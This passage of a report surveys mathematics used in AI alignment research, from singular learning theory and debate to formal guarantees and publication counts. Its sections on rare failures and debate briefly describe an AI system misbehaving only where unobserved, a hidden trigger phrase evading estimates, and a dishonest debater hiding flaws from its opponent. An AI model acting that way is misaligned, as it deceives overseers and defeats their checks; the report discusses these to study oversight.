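Suppose both small models fit the data equally well, so the first term is the same, and let n = 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and the logarithm of 9.21 is 2.22. The regular model's remaining terms come to 1 × 9.21 = 9.21. The singular model's come to ½ × 9.21 − 2.22 = 2.39. The gap of 6.82 makes the singular model about 900 times as probable. The formula ignores constants, but it is fairly accurate here. Computing the integrals directly, with all weights in the square equally likely beforehand, gives 9.45 and 3.01, and odds of about 630 to 1.

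When two solutions fit unequally well, the amount of data affects which is more probable. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and an error of 0.51 per example, and a complex one has λ = 20 and an error of 0.50. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 10 log n from its higher λ. With 5,000 examples it gains 50 and loses 85, so the simple solution is far more probable. With 20,000 it gains 200 and loses 99, so the complex solution is. The gain overtakes the loss at about 9,100 examples, and the learner then switches quite suddenly from the simple solution to the complex one.

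When two solutions do equally well in training, as with the coin-collecting agent, they have the same L, and the formula implies that the one with the lower λ is more probable. This interests alignment researchers because a developer who could measure λ might learn something about how a model will behave in new situations without having to think of those situations first.

### Measuring λ during training

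Lau and colleagues estimate λ by shaking the weights. An algorithm starts from the trained weights w\* and adds random noise at every step, while pulling the weights towards lower error and back towards w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average error while shaking − error at w\*), with β = 1/log n.

For the regular model above with n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086. Shaking the weights raises the error by about 1/1,086 on average, so the estimate is 1, the correct value. If many changes to the weights leave the error unchanged, shaking raises it less and the estimate is lower. Lau and colleagues checked the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which mathematicians know the exact answer.

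Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this estimator throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the training into stages at the points where λ̂ briefly stopped changing, and then looked for changes in the model itself:

| Training steps | Change in error | Change in λ̂ | What the model learned |
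|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which word fragment tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant that they could identify |

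The first four stages therefore match changes in what the model could do, although the estimator uses no information about those abilities. The same four stages appeared in five training runs with different random starting points. In a second model, trained on a regression task, standard measures of curvature missed three of the four stage boundaries that λ̂ showed.

Hoogland and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. We would expect a model's complexity to change when it learns something new, so the match does not show that λ drives the process. The third stage is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In the best-known examples of the Bayesian process, λ rises as the error falls, but here λ̂ fell. In the regression model it fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation as an open problem.

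The estimates of λ are probably more useful for comparing moments in training than as literal measures of complexity. The theory defines λ only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The researchers also set the noise as though there were only 100 training examples and kept the weights close to where they started. A regular model of the same size would have a λ of 1.5 million, while the estimate, λ̂, rose by a total of only about 58.

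### Choosing which rule a model learns

An experiment in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. Wang and Murfet trained models to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. They left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because a model that only counts will accept them.

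Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example would affect λ for each rule. Adding strings of correctly nested brackets followed by two extra closing ones raised λ for models that checked nesting and hardly changed it for models that counted. The theory therefore predicts that adding these strings will lead more models to count. Both rules reject the strings, so they give no direct evidence about which rule is correct.

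They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data. With the original data, the models averaged 31% accuracy on the excluded strings. With the extra strings, the average was 0.4%, and all 100 models counted. A second set of strings, designed to have the opposite effect, raised the average to about 50%. Wang and Murfet had meant this set to work by raising λ for counting, but it worked instead by lowering λ for both rules, and lowering it more for nesting. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

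The result is impressive because the bracket task has the same structure as the coin problem, and the mathematics helped the researchers choose the outcome. But they knew both rules beforehand and had trained models that used each one, whereas developers of a chat model would want to prevent rules that nobody has thought of.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Watanabe's theorems apply to Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet describe the link between the two as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says more bluntly that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to tend towards singular solutions. It then gives a partial reason by proving that a particular kind of random noise in training pulls the weights towards the more singular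 parts of the zero-error set, and that this pull becomes extremely strong close to them. The proof requires a kind of smooth function that excludes ReLU, so it doesn't cover many real networks.

Lau and colleagues found indirect evidence for the theory in an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which practitioners already knew to improve results, also lowered λ̂. This doesn't establish that the lower λ caused the better accuracy.

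Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection in a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A low λ means that many weight settings give nearly the same function, but it doesn't show that the function is sensible. One could design a model with millions of redundant ways to compute something bizarre, and that function would have a low λ. So the theory must also explain why, in ordinary networks, functions with low λ tend to work on new data. Supporters can reply that measurements are the way to find out, but they still lack the explanation.

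### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Simplex starts from prediction instead of training. Suppose a machine has two hidden states. It prints 0 with probability 80% in state A and 20% in state B, and after each digit it changes state with probability 10%. An observer who begins undecided and sees a 0 should raise the probability of A to 80%, then lower it to 74% to allow for a possible change of state. After another 0, the same two steps bring it to 84%. The observer needs only this running belief to predict the rest of the sequence as well as possible.

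With three hidden states, a belief is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The beliefs that an ideal observer would hold after every possible sequence can form a fractal when plotted this way. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of such a machine. A linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal.

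The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, with no information about hidden states. In another of the researchers' tasks, different beliefs sometimes imply the same next symbol but different later ones, and the network still represented those beliefs differently. The theory predicted a detailed shape before anyone looked for it, which searches for interesting directions seldom do. The test used ordinary linear regression, and the harder mathematics was needed only to work out what to look for. The method is difficult to extend to language because the researchers knew the machine's hidden states from having built it, and nobody knows what the corresponding states would be for a novel or an email.

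### Heuristic explanations

ARC studies failures that are too rare for testing to catch reliably. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion requests, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. A million tests without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, which is 3,000 times higher than one in a billion. The Alignment Project's *Probabilistic Methods* explains that such rates matter because an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where it can predict that nobody will notice.

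Proving that the failure never happens is almost certainly infeasible for a large network, so ARC is looking for something weaker, which researchers call a heuristic explanation. People can check each step, as in a proof, but the result is an estimate instead of a certainty. The estimate treats quantities as independent until the explanation gives a reason not to. Suppose a model fails when two neurons fire together, and each fires on 1% of inputs. With no further information, the estimate is 1% × 1%, or one input in 10,000. If someone points out that both neurons respond to the same phrase, the estimate rises to as much as one in 100. Shallow Review lists five papers on this approach.

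Extrapolating from samples is one way to estimate a failure rate too low for sampling to measure directly. Suppose a model fails when some internal score exceeds 6. In 10,000 samples, the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and none is above 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 6 is about one in a billion. But this estimate depends entirely on that assumption. A model with a secret trigger phrase could have normally distributed scores on the sampled inputs and a score of 50 on the trigger.

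In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods of estimating the probability of a rare output from small language models. Methods that modelled the activations and extrapolated beat simple sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better still. Modelling the activations is the approach closest to ARC's long-term aim, but for now it performs worse than this more targeted form of testing, at least on models of this size.

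### What a judge can decide

The mathematics discussed so far describes networks, but complexity theory can also describe the people supervising them. When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and asked how much harder the questions it could settle would be with the debaters' help.

The judge, working alone, can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. For example, the judge can check whether a given route visits every town on a list and is shorter than 500 miles.

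*With one AI system that presents an argument*, the judge can settle questions in NP, where a "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Whether any route shorter than 500 miles exists is such a question, because the system can simply show the judge one. It has no comparable way to show that no such route exists. (The theorem IP = PSPACE gives a single prover more power, but it needs a different kind of judge.)

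The judge can settle any question in PSPACE if the two opposed systems both play optimally. For many board games, that class includes the question of whether the first player can force a win on a board of any size.

Most complexity theorists believe that each of these classes is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. The first section gave one argument for the PSPACE result, and a second argument shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose the question is what a program will print after a trillion steps, and the program's memory fits on one page. The first debater gives an answer and writes down what the memory will contain halfway through. The second debater says which half contains a mistake. The first debater then writes down the memory halfway through that half, and they continue. Since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, only one step is left after 40 rounds, and the judge checks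 that step.

If the first debater's answer is wrong, then in every round at least one half contains an error, so the second debater can trace the error to a single step. If the answer is right and the first debater always gives the true contents of the memory, there is no error to find. Either way, the honest side wins, and the judge reads about 40 pages instead of following a trillion steps.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

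The proof assumes optimal play. To choose the correct half, the second debater has to know what the memory really contains, which may require running the program. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that limit.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The honest opponent knows this is false from a fast test that doesn't reveal any of the number's factors. The dishonest debater then splits the claim in two: the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and it has none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. If the number has only one factor in the range, the opponent's chance of guessing the false statement correctly in 40 rounds of such splitting is about one in a trillion.

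Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument that is hard to attack, because many true arguments also fit that description.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each half of the range a probability of 50%. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't reliably correct either number, so hiding the flaw no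 longer helps.

They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates for individual steps are slightly wrong. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps is not stable. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence is much more likely to be stable. It is unclear how many important arguments are stable, and mathematical proofs are often more like the chain.

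Two more gaps remain between the theorem and a safe system. AISI notes that such results guarantee honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions may be dishonest in 1,000 of them, and a single bad decision could do serious harm if the stakes are high. The theorems also assume that training has reached an equilibrium of the game, which nobody can yet verify for a real training run. AISI asks whether learning theory could help, for example by detecting whether a model is at a local minimum. Shallow Review lists four papers on such work under "asymptotic guarantees", meaning proofs that a safety method succeeds given enough data, training and capacity.

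### Formal guarantees and category theory

David Dalrymple, then a programme director at ARIA, argued for proof in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He said that AI systems can reach situations outside human experience, so tests designed by people will not be reliable enough. He gave the example of Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, who learned to defeat programs considered stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten a former world champion. Pelrine won by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones, a threat the programs failed to detect. Years of superhuman play had not exposed this weakness. Dalrymple also counted papers at top AI conferences and found that fewer than 0.4% mentioned proof or similar formal methods.

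A formal guarantee requires a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate that the model meets it. For example, suppose a cold store for vaccines is x degrees above its target temperature, with x negative if it is below. Every hour the controller removes a fifth of the difference, and the weather adds or subtracts up to one degree. The specification is that x must stay between −6 and 6. A suitable certificate is the range from −5 to 5. If x starts in that range, its size an hour later is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, so x never leaves the range. This calculation covers every possible sequence of weather, which no finite number of tests could do.

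For realistic systems, the certificate is much harder to find, but checking it can remain fairly easy. This suits AI, because an untrusted system can search for the certificate and people need to trust only a small program that checks it.

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to do this for systems such as electricity grids. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

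The programme uses category theory because modelling a real grid takes several kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe the current, probability describes the demand, and discrete logic describes the switches. Engineers already have a separate modelling language for each, but the programme needs proofs about the combination. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the bet is on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Circuits, flow charts and many other models are all diagrams of parts with rules for joining them, so category theory can treat them alike. The programme aims for software that can automatically combine, for example, a proof that the grid always supplies enough power with a proof that the cold store is safe whenever it has enough power. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which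 took decades to become the basis of most modern databases. The programme is due to end in 2027.

The programme has changed considerably:

- In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million phase to develop specialised machine learning, close to the deadline for applications. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected companies' general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to mathematical tools.
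- In 2026 it dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks, and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI had advanced so fast that it disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available.
- By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann and become an adviser. Her thesis, from May, adds that an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.
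- In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's notice states that its remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected.

### Can anyone specify the world?

The usual objection to this approach is that a proof is about a model, and the model may leave out something important. Suppose someone props the cold store's door open, so that the temperature can change by two degrees an hour. A store that starts 5 degrees from its target can then be 6.8 degrees away after two hours, and the vaccines are ruined even though the proof is still valid.

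For a general AI assistant, the specification would have to cover every way of harming people, including by persuasion or by accident. It would also need terms for the concepts the AI system uses, the problem natural latents are meant to solve. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* notes that the approach requires researchers to "solve ontology", meaning to decide what the world model should be made of. Dalrymple believed in 2023 that people would eventually build comprehensive world models, but accepted that formally verifying fully general AI might be impossible. He proposed using such an AI to solve particular tasks and verifying its solutions.

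Ammann's thesis partly answers the objection. It states that as AI systems take over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it devotes part of the programme to helping people write and audit them. The programme also includes checking, while a system is running, whether observations still fit the model. In the cold store, this check would detect the open door.

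Narrowing the work to cybersecurity is sensible, because a program's behaviour is much easier to specify than a society's. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified software had already withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a crewed helicopter. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each system. If this works, it will limit the damage that a misaligned AI system could do by hacking, but it will not make the AI system better aligned.

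### The Alignment Project's research areas

The broadest list of mathematics that might help comes from the Alignment Project, AISI's international fund of over £15 million. Its call for proposals includes empirical subjects and cognitive science, but these areas are mainly mathematical:

| Area | What the fund wants to know |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | What an AI system can hide, and what it can prove about itself |
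| Computational complexity theory | Which methods of oversight come with guarantees, and which guarantees are impossible |
| Economic theory and game theory | Which incentives lead AI systems to behave well, and how to prevent collusion |
| Probabilistic methods | How likely rare failures are, and how an AI system could report its own uncertainty |
| Learning theory | Which of many possible solutions training finds, and how it behaves on new data |
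| Reinforcement learning theory | When one can prove that an agent will not exploit errors in its reward |

Some of the questions in the learning theory agenda directly continue the work above. One is whether measurements of λ could predict when a model becomes more or less honest. Another is whether the calculations that Wang and Murfet used for brackets could be used to find what change in the training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour.

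Other agendas revive older programmes. The agenda on probabilistic methods includes the question of which tools from category theory could support reasoning under logical uncertainty, the problem that led MIRI to logical induction. The learning theory agenda cites Kosoy's work and calls for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware that companies use today.

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists 15 grants of up to £500,000 each. Some fund singular learning theory at Timaeus, Kosoy's agenda, and the work of Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in the proof about natural latents. Another funds a project by Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, on using language models to build large expert systems based on logic.

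## What the published record shows

The four views disagree about which mathematics alignment needs. Publications partly show which mathematics researchers have been using. Nobody has counted papers by mathematical field, but several studies have sorted them by topic. Their figures for the share of theoretical work range from 0.6% to 31%, mostly because the studies used different sources and defined the field differently.

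### Forum posts and preprints up to 2022

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the forum posts and preprints they had collected without fixing the categories in advance. They used the language model SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. An algorithm then divided the items into five groups with similar lists. The researchers looked at each group's most prolific authors and most common words to choose a name for it.

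| Group | Subject | Items | Share | Usual venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | Forum |
| Value alignment | What people want, and how to keep AI systems from acting against it | 670 | 21% | Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | arXiv |
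| AI governance | Politics, economics and institutions | 383 | 12% | Forum |

Alignment foundations was the largest group, and the researchers describe it as the field's origin. That fits the history of MIRI, whose research on logic came before most experiments on language models.

The 31% is a poor estimate of how much of the field was doing mathematics, because a few people wrote much of the foundations group. Stuart Armstrong had 154 items in it, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and Diffractor 44. The total is 444, or 45% of the group, although the share is lower if they wrote some items together. A forum post of a few paragraphs also counts as much as a long paper.

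The collection was also short of recent preprints. It started from a bibliography made in 2020, and the number of arXiv papers in it fell sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed papers, so they trained a classifier to search the server's AI section for more. With the additions, preprints had grown about as fast as forum posts. Since applied work mostly appeared as preprints, the original collection probably overstates the share of foundations in its last years. (The five groups also add up to 3,201 items, about 350 more than the posts and preprints in the paper's own list of sources.)

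Kirchner and colleagues warn that items in the same group do not necessarily share a method. An essay on what it means to have a goal could easily be grouped with a proof about logical induction.

### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro's study is the best source on how topics have shifted, because they applied the same definitions to six years of papers. They were studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, not the mathematics it uses. They analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. About three-quarters came from machine-learning conferences, most of the rest from language-processing conferences, and 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society.

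Language models from the DeepSeek family classified the papers using only their titles and abstracts. A first pass picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second pass, with longer instructions, kept 2,182 of them and assigned each to a topic.

The share of safety papers on agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Multiplying the published shares by the number of safety papers gives a less dramatic picture:

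| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |

Agent foundations fell from one in six safety papers in 2020 to one in 160 in 2025, though the number published each year hardly changed. Silva and Oduro found 37 agent foundations papers over the six years, including 23 from 2021 to 2024, or about six a year. To keep its 2020 share, the topic would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

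Thirty-four papers are a small base, and Silva and Oduro mark shares from years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. A single misclassified paper would change the 2020 share by three percentage points. If we treat the 34 as a random sample of the safety papers that people might have published that year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 34%. Even 8% is far above 0.6%, so the small sample doesn't explain the fall in share. The count of eight is less certain, because a second language model put papers in the same topic group as the main one 85% of the time, and a few disagreements could easily halve or double such a small category.

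Almost none of the thousand or so extra safety papers a year in the conference count were about agent foundations. The drop also doesn't show that researchers gave up on the subject. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and the collection never included forum posts. Agent foundations work had appeared mostly on the forum, so the count can't show whether it grew or declined there.

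Other theoretical work is harder to see in this data. Silva and Oduro class learning theory as general machine learning, along with any other paper that has no safety, ethics or reliability focus. A theorem about which solutions training tends to find might be very important to alignment and still fall outside their safety class. Their figures are therefore little help in judging whether support has grown or fallen for the view that advanced mathematics should explain trained networks.

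How much mathematics safety research contains depends on what counts as safety research, such as whether a proof that a robot's controller is stable belongs to it. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) classified papers from many of the same conferences as Silva and Oduro, but used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, verification and all research on explaining models. Silva and Oduro matched the two sets of labels. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro had labelled only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

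Silva and Oduro may have better evidence than they have reported. Their coding scheme has one label for papers whose method is formal theory and another for papers whose evidence is a formal proof. Their reported results cover benchmarks, attacks, studies of model internals and several other types, but not these two. They intend to release the coded data once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Anyone could then count the papers with proofs, though only those whose abstracts mention them.

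### Proofs in the older safety literature

A broader definition of safety brings in more proofs, and they are of a different kind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They screened 2,783 papers by title, abstract and then full text, and kept 383. About 10% of those, or roughly 38 papers, presented algorithms with analytical proofs, often without any experiments. Silva and Oduro found about as many papers on agent foundations in a collection of conference papers many times larger.

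Few of the proofs they describe in that group resemble FairBot. Some put a limit on an algorithm's error, and some show that an agent will respect a constraint. Others use Lyapunov functions, a standard tool of control theory. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding one proves that the system will eventually settle down. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found papers that use mathematics to study rational agents and artificial general intelligence, but they count these separately as theoretical frameworks.

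Control theory has hardly come up in the debate between the four views, though Wentworth does recommend it, only at a basic level. A reader of engineering journals, however, might conclude that safety mathematics is control theory.

A survey can also miss theory because nobody searched for it. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by who cites whom and found 15,197 papers in groups related to safety. They began with keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so theoretical work could appear only if it fell into the same groups. They say the three areas are not meant to cover all of AI safety.

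### The Shallow Review of 2025

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers both papers and forum posts, which makes it the best recent check on the conference figures. Its editors sorted work from December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. Adding up the outputs listed under each agenda gives 772:

| Part of the review | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and studying models from the outside | 222 | 29% |
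| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems with many agents or many users | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

The total excludes a separate list of outputs by company because many of them probably also appear under an agenda. Some outputs may still be in the table twice, since the editors let one item belong to several agendas.

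The Shallow Review theory pages divide 65 outputs among nine agendas. The two closest to MIRI's original programme, agent foundations and tiling agents, have 14, or under 2% of all outputs in the review. Mathematical work also appears elsewhere in the review, which lists 6 outputs on debate, 5 on formal guarantees, 14 on how models change during training, 13 on the geometry of their representations, and 12 on game theory for several AI systems. Counting all 50 of these along with the 65 theory outputs would bring the share to 15%. That figure is too high, since many of the 50 are experiments and some of the theory outputs are arguments in prose. Heavily mathematical work probably made up about a tenth of the field's public output in 2025.

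These numbers depend on how the editors found the work. According to their *Methodology* page, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and several people's lists of links. This produced about 3,300 candidates. A language model made a first selection but left out whole kinds of work, so the editors went through the candidates again, first with a more cautious automatic filter and then by hand. They admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about, so a theorist who spends the year on unpublished notes would be missing.

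The review can't show a trend either. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The editors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would take 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase came from a more thorough search. They also changed the categories.

Readers also found mistakes. A reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that the three outputs listed for its research had working links but made-up titles. A critique listed beside them did not exist. The reader suspected that a language model had caused the errors, and the editors had used one to extract details such as titles. The mistakes don't change the count of outputs, because the three links were correct, but they are a reason to check an entry before relying on it.

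The figures of 31% of items on foundations by 2022, 8% on theory in 2025, and 0.6% on agent foundations at conferences that year come from different collections and measure different categories, so together they are not evidence of a steep decline. Only Silva and Oduro's numbers are comparable over time, and they show a small group of theorists that stayed about the same size while the field grew enormously.

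### From topics to mathematics

None of these studies records which mathematics a paper uses. The table below gives this report's guesses, based on the kinds of work described in the earlier sections. Nobody has tested them against a sample of papers.

| Research area | Mathematics typically used | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Linear algebra, probability, some optimisation | Tool |
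| Evaluations | Statistics | Tool |
| Training and controlling models | Probability, optimisation | Notation or tool |
| Learning dynamics | Statistics, learning theory, algebraic geometry | Tool, sometimes theorem |
| Debate and other ways to supervise AI | Statistics in experiments, complexity and game theory in proofs | Tool or theorem |
| Systems of several agents | Game theory | Notation or tool, sometimes theorem |
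| Formal guarantees | Logic, probability, category theory | Theorem |
| Agent foundations | Logic, probability, information theory, learning theory | Theorem, or none |

If this reading is roughly right, most alignment work uses the kind of mathematics that Nanda and Smith recommend. Interpretability, evaluations, and work on controlling and studying models from the outside make up 79% of the outputs in the Shallow Review.

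A paper's label is weak evidence of the mathematics it uses. The review lists 44 outputs under "sparse coding", its heading for work on sparse autoencoders, and a paper that trains an autoencoder would have the same label as one that proves its features are unique. A label like "theory" can be even less informative. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that fully coded 85 papers, defines its category of theory proposals as arguments for ways of thinking about the problem, so an essay with no mathematical symbols would qualify.

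Topic labels also hide changes within a topic. Interpretability research could become much more or much less mathematical while its share of the field stayed the same. A count of papers by topic would not change, for example, if researchers replaced learned directions with a network's own neurons or with descriptions in plain English.

### Counting mathematics in the text

Labels are such indirect evidence that measuring the mathematics itself would be better. People have tried several ways of doing this for science in general, but each would give misleading results for alignment papers, for a different reason.

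The easiest method is to count how many alignment papers on arXiv are also listed under mathematics, but this could miss some mathematical work because several of the relevant fields are categorized under computer science. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), which took theorems from 20,144 papers, treats information theory, computational complexity and logic in computer science as categories on the border of mathematics and samples them separately. A complexity theorist who proves something about debate may not list the paper under mathematics. Papers in applied categories can also contain proofs. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) lists about 12,600 theorems under computer vision.

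Keywords are no better a guide to the mathematics in use. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted the keywords attached to safety papers from 1985 to 2019. "Fuzzy systems", which work with degrees of truth between yes and no, came up 929 times, and "optimization" 899 times. Yet optimisation is part of training almost every neural network, and few people in alignment have used a fuzzy system. Linear algebra and probability are not among the eleven most common tools and techniques. Authors choose keywords to help readers find a paper, and readers rarely search for mathematics as routine as matrix multiplication. Searching the full text would instead overstate routine mathematics, because standard terms such as cross-entropy would dominate the results.

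Counting equations would do little to distinguish one paper from another. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Graph Neural Network* (2022) reports that 760,041 of 934,287 arXiv papers, or 81%, had at least one equation that software could extract. Most of these papers came from fields such as physics and mathematics, so the share for alignment is probably lower. An equation could also be anything from a definition of accuracy to a step in a proof.

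The symbols inside the equations are more useful. *Towards Math-Aware Automated Classification and Similarity Search of Scientific Publications* (2021) cites Watt's earlier finding that counting a paper's symbols is enough to sort it roughly into a mathematical subfield. Counting symbols might identify papers on provability logic, which use boxes and arrows. It would probably work less well on most alignment papers, which share the same sums, logarithms and gradients because they describe the same kind of training.

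*Scienceography* (2012) counted theorems by searching the source files of papers. It found at least one theorem in 71% of mathematics papers and 48% of computer science papers. Among papers with theorems, those in mathematics averaged 5.5 and those in computer science averaged 4.9. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) counts equations only in the main text, but includes proofs in appendices. A count that skipped appendices would miss many proofs, because conferences limit the length of the main text.

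*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes "spurious theorems", which lend authority to experiments without supporting their conclusions. One of its two authors recalls an experienced colleague telling him early in his PhD that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of its depth. The other gives an example from his own work. Counting theorems would classify that paper as theory, but its discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had limited relevance to the algorithm he was proposing.

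A language model can sort thousands of papers by a definition that no keyword captures, but even a low false-positive rate can inflate the count for a rare category. Suppose a model correctly labels every agent foundations paper but also gives that label to one in every hundred other papers. In Silva and Oduro's set of 1,282 safety papers from 2025, it would find the eight real ones and wrongly add about 13, making the count more than twice the true figure.

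People can correct such errors if they check the labels. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of software projects, a model only proposed labels. One author decided every final label, and a second reviewer verified the most important ones. The models suited the task best when the evidence was easy to check and least when the task required judging someone's intent. It is easy to check whether an appendix contains a proof, but deciding whether that proof supports the paper's main claim is much more like judging intent.

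### A count that would settle the matter

A direct count would require taking a fair sample of the field, reading whole papers, and recording what the mathematics is used for in each. Nobody has done this for alignment, but existing methods would be enough.

To build the sample, the researchers would list every alignment paper, preprint, forum post and laboratory report for each year from, say, 2016 to 2025. A paper and the forum post announcing it would count as one item. They would then draw 400 items at random from each year. The early years may have fewer than 400, and for those they would read every item. Because people disagree so much about what safety includes, the researchers should also mark whether each item meets a narrow definition, a broad one or both, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the definition.

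*The coding.* For every mathematical field, a coder would choose one of four codes: absent, notation, tool or theorem. Coders would read appendices and copy out the passage that justifies each code, so that others could check it. They would also need a rule that standard training formulas don't count. Here is how some of the work in earlier sections might come out:

| Work | Codes |
|---|---|
| The refusal direction | Linear algebra: tool |
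| FairBot | Logic: theorem. Game theory: notation |
| Measuring the learning coefficient during training | Algebraic geometry: tool. Statistics: tool |
| How many features a network can store | Linear algebra: theorem. Combinatorics: theorem |
| A chat model trained in the usual way, with its error reported | Information theory: absent |

Some of these codes are arguable. A coder might well say that the FairBot argument uses game theory as a tool, because it is about the Prisoner's Dilemma throughout. For the algebraic geometry, a coder should perhaps also record that the researchers could run the estimator without being able to prove the theorem behind it. A separate code for the level of mathematics a reader needs, from first-year to graduate, would make the results much more useful to students.

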